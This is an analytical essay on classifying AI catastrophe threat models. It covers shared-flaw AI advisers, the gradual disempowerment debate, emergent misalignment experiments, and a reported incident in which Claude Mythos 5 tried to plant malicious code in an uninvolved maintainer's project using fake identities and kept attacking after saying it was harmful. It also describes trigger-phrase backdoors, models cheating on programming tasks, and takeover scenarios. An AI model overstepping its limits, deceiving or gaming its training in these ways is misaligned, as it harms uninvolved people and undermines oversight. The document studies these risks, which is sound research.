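In an invented proposal called "the common adviser", forty governments rely on AI systems for advice in emergencies. Different suppliers built the systems, but all on the same underlying model, which underestimates diseases that spread before people feel ill. When such a disease appears, every system recommends waiting, and ministers who ask another system for a second opinion get the same answer. In earlier epidemics, some governments acted early and others copied them, but this time none does. Hospitals, power stations and food distributors lose too many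 workers to function, and civilisation collapses.

The danger comes from the failures happening together. Suppose ten of the governments each have a 10 percent chance of receiving disastrous advice. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten receive it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, the average number of badly advised governments is one.

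Better advice might not reduce the risk of all the governments failing together. Suppose ten governments each replace an independent adviser that has a 10 percent chance of failing with a shared model that has a 5 percent chance. Each government halves its own risk, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from one in ten billion to one in twenty.

The nearest predecessor is research on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a genetically uniform crop. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when employers use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one employer using it alone.

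The **removal test** takes one element out of a scenario and checks whether the harm still happens. Suppose governments rely on AI advisers that share a flaw and are all wrong about a disease. If each government had an independently built adviser instead, the joint failure almost certainly wouldn't happen, so the shared flaw is essential. The scenario doesn't need misaligned AI, because the advisers are trying to help, and it doesn't need a terrorist or a dictator. Governments might also adopt the advisers without any pressure from rivals, just because they are cheap and usually right. The proposal therefore looks new compared with a baseline of takeover, misuse and competition, but the work on monoculture already covers shared flaws.

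**Remedy.** Perfect alignment would not remove the risk, because a well-meaning adviser can still be mistaken, but the remedies for monoculture would. Suppliers could use different underlying models, and governments could keep experts who can overrule the advice. The CVE rules suggest counting the forty failures as one, since they come from the same faulty model. The rules would suggest counting them separately if the model's output had included a warning that the forecast was unreliable and ministers had ignored it, because there would then have been a safe way to use the model and each government would have made its own mistake.

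**Endpoint and people harmed.** In the hiring research, employers make poorer choices and some applicants lose out, whereas in "the common adviser" billions of people could die. That outcome is far worse, but the difference comes from what the algorithm controls rather than how it fails.

**Early evidence.** If the proposal is right, advisers from different suppliers should make the same mistakes on the same test questions, and governments should begin to respond more similarly to minor emergencies. We would expect both under the monoculture argument, but have no particular reason to expect either under the argument about power-seeking AI. This test therefore separates the proposal from AI takeover but not from monoculture, its closest predecessor.

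**Persistence.** After the disaster, the survivors would know that the advice had been wrong and could stop following it, so the proposer has to explain why they would never recover. If the explanation is that officials have relied on AI for so long that nobody can govern without it, the threat is systemic control loss, which is already known. If an army or a misaligned AI seizes power during the chaos, that is also a known case. Without an addition of this kind, the proposal describes a catastrophe from which humanity might recover.

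The result is "new cause of a known pathway". Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" already includes a society that collapses when it can't respond to a crisis, and identical bad advice is another way for the response to fail. In Christiano's "bang", automated systems also fail in large numbers, but each failure helps cause the next, whereas the common advisers all fail at once for the same reason. As a safeguard, isolating the systems from one another might stop a chain of failures, but it wouldn't correct a flaw they all started with.

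The proposal could still be useful. Someone might test the advisers that governments use and find that they share a dangerous blind spot. This would be new evidence, and it would give those governments a specific problem to fix.

### Do the categories depend on their purpose?

One objection is that threats have no natural boundaries between them, so it makes no sense to ask whether a category is new. Bales acknowledges that dividing harms into kinds has a "pragmatic component". Christiano went further in an online question-and-answer session. He thinks of a threat model as something each person can make for themselves to describe the space of possible threats. On this view, researchers choose how to divide up that space, and they shouldn't expect to discover threats one by one from a short list.

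The history of the existing categories supports this objection. In 2016, software analysts gave two flaws in the same version of a product a single identifier if they were of the same type. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), from HSSEDI, a research institute serving the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed counting independently fixable flaws instead. The aim was to make counting simpler and faster as the number of reported flaws grew. Under the new method, two flaws that had shared an identifier could be counted separately without any change in the software.

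AI researchers also disagree about how to categorise threat models. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's team judged threat models by how well they helped to generate and prioritise research projects. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls the team's classification inadequate because some of the technical causes need finer distinctions. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes, partly as a provocation, that researchers stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment because the distinction isn't useful.

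The objection is right that which differences count depends on our purpose, but once we have chosen a purpose, the answer depends on facts. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophe, the important differences are the ones that affect what would prevent it. Whether an obedient AI army could help a president seize power depends on facts about armies and AI, not on how anyone labels the risk. Disinformation spread on Monday belongs in the same category as disinformation spread on Tuesday because any sensible measure against one would also work against the other.

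Christiano's own view also leaves room for discovery, because a set of categories can have gaps even if its boundaries could have been drawn differently. In the same session, he mentioned possibilities that he thought nobody had written up very well, in which humans are fragile and a fairly weak AI takes over when the world falls apart. Bales later described something similar in his takeover route.

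People with different purposes may still reach different results and both be right. A researcher designing honesty training has good reason to treat "Deep Deceptiveness" as a separate problem, because the usual detectors wouldn't solve it. A government official deciding whether to plan for AI takeover can reasonably group it with other cases of misaligned AI. The assessor should therefore record the purpose with the result, along with the definition of misalignment and the list of known causes and remedies they used.

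## Worked case: gradual disempowerment

The best-documented dispute over whether a threat model is new concerns gradual disempowerment. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as AI takes over the work people do, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Tom Davidson, who had worked on AI-enabled coups, thinks the convincing versions of this scenario are cases of misaligned AI or of a few people gaining too much power. Several of the paper's authors have publicly answered him and other critics.

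### Systems that need people

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
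4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, humans will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on the second claim. A government that lets its people starve loses its taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to feed them whether or not it cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this protection because we have never lived without it.

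Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so businesses profit mainly by selling people what they want. Most people get their money by working, and labour receives about 60 percent of income. If AI does the same jobs better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages and with them their influence over what the economy produces. Suppose labour's share fell from $60 in every $100 of income to $10, and the owners of the machines spent most of the other $90 on more machines. The economy would then mostly produce things that machines need. People might still get richer for a while if the economy grew quickly enough, even as their share of it shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure basic necessities.

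The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to spread, so those that killed or impoverished their followers tended to die out. AI systems can now write, compose and keep people company, and they may come to exchange ideas mostly with one another. Ideas that are terrible for humans could then spread, because they would no longer depend on healthy, productive humans.

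Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A state that can tax AI profits instead, and leave administration and fighting to machines, has much less reason to listen to its voters. Rentier states, which live on income from oil or other natural resources, are a partial precedent. Citizens could revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold them off.

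People normally use one of these systems to correct another. If automation destroyed their jobs, for instance, they might vote for laws to protect workers. But the companies that profit from automation would have more money to spend on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would automate further and have even more to spend. Meanwhile, the state would depend increasingly on taxes from those companies, and AI would produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters think.

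Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They also want research on how to align whole social systems rather than single AI systems. They don't think anybody has a convincing plan.

### What the authors claim is new

Kulveit and colleagues don't claim to be the first to describe a slow loss of control. They name predecessors including Christiano's 2019 post, Critch's work on the production web, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. They also repeat the common misreading that Christiano's post argues against a sudden loss of control.

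"Gradual Disempowerment" presents three points as distinctive. The first is that institutions have served people largely because they needed people. The second is that losing this protection could lead to catastrophe even without a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. The third is that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent that catastrophe.

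Only the last point directly contradicts the older argument about misaligned AI, and most of the dispute has been about that point. *Position* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, so the idea is also in the peer-reviewed part of the baseline.

### Davidson's three conditions

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls the idea a useful way of looking at power concentration and misalignment, but not an important risk of its own kind. He says he hasn't heard a version that meets all of these conditions:

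1. It doesn't depend crucially on misaligned AI.
2. It leaves *all* humans without power, not just most of them.
3. It is about as plausible as takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup.

Davidson thinks there are coherent stories in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment. He guesses they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those had a 10 percent chance, these stories would have about a 1 percent chance.

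One of the paper's authors objected that the third condition sets too high a bar, because a threat model can be plausible enough to be worth considering without being as likely as the best-known dangers. Davidson agreed that he should qualify his statement. The objection is right about novelty, since whether a threat model is new doesn't depend on how plausible it is. The third condition still helps in deciding how much effort to spend on a danger, which is partly what Davidson wanted to know.

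### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's main economic objection is that humanity can keep its income even if people lose their wages, because machines earn money for their human owners. In an economy with $60 of wages and $40 of income from capital, all $100 would go to the owners of capital after full automation. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to build more computers. AI would have little left to save. Governments could also tax its earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

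Kulveit replied that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, and that people can't live on redistributed taxes unless the state keeps paying. The plan therefore relies more on the state just when the state needs its citizens less. Davidson asked why this would be a bigger problem than it is today, since property already depends on the state. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also co-wrote the paper, answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

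Kulveit also pointed out that someone can own or rule a thing in name only. The British tax office still collects revenue on behalf of the king, who has very little say in how much is collected or how it is spent. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power through a subtle drift. Charles I and Louis XVI fought their parliaments and were executed, and later monarchs gave way for fear of the same fate. On this view, the closest parallel would be AI systems that violently overthrow a few governments, after which the rest surrender. The objection is a good one, because the history of monarchy is evidence that a title can become empty but poor evidence that this happens without violence or the threat of it.

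Duvenaud used a better example in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, published in January 2026. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He expects the real danger to come late. People might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling, until land or energy became scarce. An acre that supports one family might by then support millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might consider it selfish to keep the family there. But he admits he doesn't have a "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

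The ownership argument is a strong reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose their economic power, but it is much less reassuring for people who live on wages and own almost nothing. Davidson agrees, and says the economic forces described in the paper point strongly towards a concentration of wealth among humans. He also says this route to concentrated power is importantly different from a coup, since nobody has to plan it.

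Davidson argues similarly that even if AI produces most culture, humans with money will still decide what to pay for, and people whose tastes ruin their lives will lose status and imitators. Kulveit thinks this relies too much on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given, even though culture does much to shape them. He notes that anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence the opinions of some of the richest people in the world. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI systems that produce the culture. That may not help if the owners are companies competing for attention, since such companies already profit from material that nobody would choose on reflection.

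### Could mild misalignment last?

According to Davidson, gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, meaning it doesn't want to take over but doesn't quite represent people's interests either. If AI is badly misaligned, it will seek power, which is the oldest threat model. If it is very well aligned, he thinks people will get the warnings and help they need.

He doubts that this situation would last. While society slowly drifted off course, people could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each doing more than a century's worth of human thinking every year. If these systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they could help build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they made no progress because they were secretly sabotaging the work, they would be power-seeking after all.

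Davidson sees a possible exception, in which the AIs doing the research pursue good scores without caring whether they solve the problem, but hide nothing. He expects people to notice this and try to fix it, though he allows they might fail. People might also know how to build truthful AI that serves human interests and choose not to.

His argument is persuasive as long as people can recognise success, but less so if an AI system does well on everything we can check and goes wrong only over decades. In that case, a thousand fast researchers with the same blind spot might not find the problem.

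He also argues that gradual problems can wait. By the time a takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to resist, but a slow decline would give people years to study it and respond with better tools than they have now. This argument is about when to work on the problem, not whether it is new. It also assumes people will still have enough influence to respond once they understand what is happening, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

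### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then makes the strongest case he can for the view he rejects. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for particular customers. The best-performing AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, although they give their owners only a little of what the owners want and spend more than 99 percent of the resources on their own worthless aims.

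People who profit from an arrangement like this tend to find reasons to approve of it. Some decide that AI systems deserve to pursue their own preferences or to take humanity's place, and others stop caring about what happens in 20 years. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. A minority sees the problem and invests carefully, but its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking because it is reluctant to found AI companies. If voters decide how humanity will use the resources of space, the minority is outvoted.

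In Davidson's story, the leaders don't stop this partly because they have no strong selfish reason to act. There are hundreds of them, they distrust one another, and they aren't going to die. They also struggle to make enforceable agreements. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting its code and training data, but the other country refuses because it thinks the inspector might be a spy.

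Davidson also considers a version of the story in which alignment is solved. Companies could build truthful AI but don't sell it because flattery is more popular, and eventually their own executives have no honest adviser either. He found this more convincing than he had expected and calls it a coherent threat model. He still doesn't consider it a large risk, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and a company can always keep an honest model for its own use.

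The two sides are closer than the opening of Davidson's essay suggests. He accepts that misalignment without power-seeking could disempower humanity, and that economic, political and cultural changes could concentrate power without any group trying to seize it. But he rejects the claim that a world with well-aligned AI is at all likely to end with nobody in charge.

### Would an AI loyal to each user be enough?

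Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the same point in the online discussion of the paper. He doubted that the catastrophe could happen if developers could easily make every AI system do what its user wants, and he cited similar objections by Christiano and Kosoy to the production web. He argued that besides getting warnings from their AI advisers, people could have AI invest and bargain for them, copying whatever strategies worked for everyone else. Someone who started with a thousandth of the world's wealth could then expect to keep about that share, even if rivals reached no agreement.

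Duvenaud granted that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough, depending on how hard it is to avoid a race to the bottom. If coordination is difficult, people may understand the danger and still fail to avoid it. He imagined a government that builds a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Officials argue over whether its instructions should put world peace or national interests first, and they settle on a muddled compromise. Factions keep editing the instructions until the AI, without ever disobeying, is devoted to the growth of one part of the power structure and everyone else is marginalized.

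Kulveit replied that companies and governments, not private individuals, develop most AI and will align it with themselves. Even presidents and chief executives often serve their institution more than they direct it. A minister might ask a government AI how to stop gradual disempowerment and learn that it would take drastic reform of the state, which the AI isn't allowed to help with.

Greenblatt answered that board members, shareholders and officials want to keep their own power. They wouldn't hand an organisation over to an AI if that left them with no say in it, and they can refuse without coordinating with anyone. Another of the paper's authors later suggested that such leaders might agree if they were offered a hundred years of wealth and power before the AI took over. Once some leaders accept such terms, the others have to keep up with them or lose their influence sooner.

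The discussion also produced a small model of the race. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week. Team B gives its AI the same order but adds that the team's humans must stay in charge. A defender of the paper predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would lose control.

Greenblatt thought the prediction depended on alignment. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's AI does and let the humans decide how to use what it wins, so B keeps nearly a 50 percent chance of winning. If it isn't solved, suppose B spends an extra month on it and has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Suppose also that B could have started anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. B stays in front only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is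 therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it was. This is a large drop, but it happens because alignment is hard, which is the older threat model.

Good advice also helps only if leaders want it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, observed that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. Leaders who ignore human experts may also ignore an AI, or choose one that agrees with them. Byrnes was torn, because he also found the optimistic argument plausible.

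Greenblatt's objection is most convincing for people who already have power, who would have excellent advice and both the means and an obvious motive to act on it. But he concedes that power could end up very unequal, and an ordinary citizen with a loyal AI is in a weaker position than he describes. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves, since they won't want citizens to have an AI that could organise a coup or even a very effective protest.

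### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that these scenarios improve on purely technical forecasts by including the economy, politics and culture, but he thinks they treat society as passive. The feedback in them always makes the danger worse, and people never organise to push back.

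Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which people broke threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI companies, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their autonomy.

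He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Global disempowerment would have to happen despite all of these differences. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react strongly enough to the *expected* arrival of powerful AI to change how AI develops. People who react to a forecast of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

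The Luddites lost, though, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need workers, so past labour movements may have had leverage that future ones would lack. Jedlička also says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

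Duvenaud's later account does include conflict. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and could spend all day blocking roads, with AI to help them organise, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. In this version, resistance provokes the government to take away people's freedoms. That partly answers Jedlička, but it makes the story less gradual, and a government that crushes dissent with loyal machines is already familiar from the argument about totalitarianism.

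### Looking for evidence

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first systematic, large-scale analysis of patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. In some conversations, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and the user seemed to follow them word for word. Other users treated the assistant as an authority figure. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower the user became more common over time, for uncertain reasons.

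This is evidence that some individuals hand over decisions they might be expected to make themselves, but not yet that economies or governments are becoming less responsive to people. A country could have healthy elections even if many of its citizens let an AI write their messages to a partner.

Figures on how much people use AI don't show whether they are being disempowered either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or may be getting much more of what they want with less effort. The paper suggests supplementing the figures with interviews and other social research.

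Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, come closer to a direct measure. They recommend that organisations track how many humans are in their "decisive coalitions", the groups able to settle a decision. In an invented committee of five that decides by majority, if AI systems replace two members, every majority still includes at least one human. If they replace a third, they can outvote the humans every time. The third replacement looks no more dramatic than the first two, since each removes just one person, but it changes who is in control. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they still have the expertise to put humans back in charge.

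Duvenaud mentions plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much agency people are losing. To test long-range forecasting, he also hopes to train language models only on texts from before a certain date, such as 1950, and see how well they predict what happened next. For now, his estimates are based on argument. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. Davidson, who has considered many of the same arguments, thinks the distinctive part of the threat is small.

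### Applying the novelty tests

The removal test gives different results for different groups. Without misaligned AI, terrorists or plotters, ordinary citizens can still lose their influence because companies and governments no longer need them. But the owners of capital and the leaders of powerful states seem to lose control only if there is either misaligned AI or a coordination failure that their advisers can foresee but can't prevent. The baseline already includes an example of such a coordination failure in Critch's boards of directors, each of which stops supervising its AI to keep up with the others.

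To apply the remedy test, suppose that every AI system tries to do what its operators want and that inspectors catch every secret loyalty. An elected government could still neglect citizens whose work it doesn't need, so the danger to ordinary people remains. The danger to everyone, including those in power, largely disappears if Greenblatt is right, but it remains if Kulveit is right that the operators are institutions that don't reliably serve even their own leaders.

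Comparing the harm adds little, since the baseline contained permanent disempowerment long before 2025.

Gradual disempowerment is more distinctive in the early evidence it predicts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments and companies should become less responsive to people as they depend less on human labour, even where their AI does what it is told. The argument about power-seeking AI doesn't predict this, and the argument about coups predicts that a group will plot to seize power. Researchers could look for the pattern by comparing governments that rely on taxing workers with governments that don't. Rentier states already provide some data, although their oil revenue replaces only taxes on workers, while AI could also replace civil servants.

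Persistence is the hardest test for the version in which everyone loses power, for the reasons Davidson gives about mild misalignment. The version in which a small group of owners stays in charge could last longer, because the owners would have the wealth and motive to preserve it, but that version is a case of power concentration.

The mechanism counts as a "new cause of a known pathway". The new cause is that people stop being necessary, and the steps that follow resemble those in Christiano's "whimper" and in the production web. Chin groups gradual disempowerment with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, since both are unintentional processes with many agents and feedback between them. This is reasonable as a broad grouping, but Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a trigger to bring about a collapse, and the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe does not. The mechanism might deserve its own category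 if someone explained convincingly how well-aligned AI could leave even the most powerful people with no control, but nobody has done so yet.

Earlier writers had already described both versions of the endpoint, one in which a few people hold power permanently and one in which nobody does.

The remedies are partly new. Davidson suggests the state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Every citizen would then have an income that didn't depend on a political decision each year. This could protect people whose labour is worth nothing, but it wouldn't stop a misaligned AI or a general using a robot army to seize power. Better alignment would remove the danger in the version that depends on mild misalignment, but that remedy isn't new, since researchers are already working on it for other reasons.

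## Worked cases: failures first seen in experiments

Kulveit and colleagues presented gradual disempowerment as an argument with a cause, a pathway and an endpoint. An experiment usually fills in only one or two fields of the record. It shows that a model did something alarming when researchers trained or tested it, but not how that behavior would lead to a permanent catastrophe.

The assessor has to decide whether a failure first seen in an experiment is new evidence or a new mechanism. New evidence makes a step in a published argument more or less likely. A new mechanism is a step, or a reason for a step, that the published arguments lack. Surprise is a poor guide, since people can know about a mechanism for years and still badly underestimate how often it operates. The rule from software security works better, which is to ask whether some fix would stop the new failure but not the known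 one.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans or gave users dangerous advice. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is probably the fairer figure.

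Two variations help explain the result. In one, the training code had the same security flaws, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone can't explain the hostility. In the other, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the prompt contained the trigger and seemed normal otherwise.

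Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models, some of them very small, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside affected models that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model more hostile, and training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

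One explanation is that the model already has a rough idea of a malicious character from its pretraining text, and training on bad code makes that character more likely to appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. A model's internal activity before the bad training helped to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The training also shifted that activity in similar directions for the training prompts and unrelated questions. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no strong run in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, so it would be an overstatement to say that the model turned evil.

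Goal misgeneralization doesn't clearly cover these results. The agent that collected useless keys drew the wrong lesson from good feedback, whereas these models were trained on bad examples. The training directly encouraged the insecure code, but no example encouraged the hostile answers, which makes them harder to classify. They are a failure of generalization, but it isn't clear that a *goal* has generalized. A model that is hostile in a fifth of its answers may have learned something more like a role, which it plays inconsistently.

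The fixes differ too. More varied numbers of keys and boxes might have fixed the key collector but would do nothing about the hostility that came from training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues prevented that hostility just by changing the stated reason for the request. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a more realistic setting. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned in other ways. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but became much less misaligned in those other ways.

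By that standard, emergent misalignment is a new mechanism for someone studying how training works, but at most a new cause of a known pathway for someone studying catastrophe, because a hostile model would still have to gain power in the usual way. Emergent misalignment also makes specification gaming look more serious, because an error in the feedback might change how the model behaves everywhere, not just teach it one bad habit as people had assumed.

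The remaining steps are large. The hostility would have to become a lasting goal, and the model would have to conceal it. The version with a trigger phrase concealed its hostility only in the sense that nobody had supplied the phrase. The model would also need the ability and opportunity to take power, and humanity would have to be unable to take it back. If a plan has ten steps and the model independently chooses the hostile action at each step with a probability of 20 percent, it completes the plan about once in ten million attempts. Real choices aren't independent, and a model that has started on a plan may be much more likely to continue. The risk therefore depends a good deal on how consistently models choose hostile actions.

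### Wrong in one direction or in all directions

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this. They ask whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Their method is to give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

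Suppose an AI system should order 10 tonnes of grain, and we run it four times. If it orders 13 tonnes every time, its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, for a total error of 9. If it orders 7, 13, 7 and 13 tonnes, it is right on average, so its bias is 0. Its variance, the average squared distance from its own mean, is 9. The total error is the same, but the first system is wrong in a consistent way and the second is erratic. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. (For multiple-choice questions they use a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

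The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because models reason longer on hard problems. But when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

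Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, which is about the simplest form of goal pursuit. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. They seemed to learn what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

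Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. If so, the argument about misaligned power-seeking is somewhat weaker, because a takeover requires a system to pursue its goal consistently for a long time. Deception would be especially hard to sustain. A system with an independent 1 percent chance of revealing its intentions in each conversation would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 conversations without revealing them.

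This conclusion calls for caution because incoherence is a *share* of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable in every respect. In an invented example, squared bias falls from 60 to 5 and variance falls from 40 to 15. Incoherence rises from 40 to 75 percent, even though the improved model is much less erratic. Someone worried about takeover cares about how erratic a system is in absolute terms, and by that measure the trend may well support their concern.

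Most of the tasks also have a right answer that the model is trying to give. When a model can't solve a chemistry problem and guesses differently each time, we learn little about its goals. A power-seeking system would have good reason to get the chemistry right, so this measure would barely detect it. The safety questions come closer to testing goals, but for the open-ended ones the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied, because bias has no clear meaning without a correct answer.

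Hägele and colleagues raise the most important limitation themselves, which is that they studied tasks they believe rewarded what they were meant to reward. If developers specify a goal badly, the training objective itself adds bias that making the model more capable won't remove, and this bias would dominate as the other errors shrink towards zero. This is specification gaming, and the paper recommends more work on it. Its results therefore count mainly against the idea that a capable system will acquire a stable goal of its own by accident, and not against the idea that it will faithfully learn a badly specified one.

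The result is new evidence, this time against a known mechanism. Incoherence could also cause a disaster, but the baseline already contains accidents, and Critch's "flash war" starts with a malfunction. Much more would have to go wrong for erratic failures to become existential, because they tend to cancel out over many systems and don't resist correction. Hägele and colleagues could reduce variance by averaging several attempts at the same question, but that won't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as launching a missile. A proposer would therefore need to describe an erratic system in charge of something irreversible, and explain why many systems would fail together and why the survivors couldn't recover.

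### An attack on a real software project

The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, a stronger model was much more persistent during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In the exercise, a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, having deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

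In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across all the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

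The exercise itself partly explains the behaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution, and very hard tasks may make models more likely to break rules. But UK AISI says this isn't the full explanation, because a model sometimes acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters, so it might have made an honest mistake. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident offline in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work, stopped the replay just before the attack, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Then they let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

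With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Most of the other models they tested also frequently attacked where they said it would cause harm. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models.

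The replays show that a model can answer an ethical question correctly and still act against its answer when it has a task to finish. This bears on the dispute about whether AI systems will have scruples, because Thorstad took some comfort from GPT-4o's answer to such a question, in which it refused to cure cancer by giving everyone tumours.

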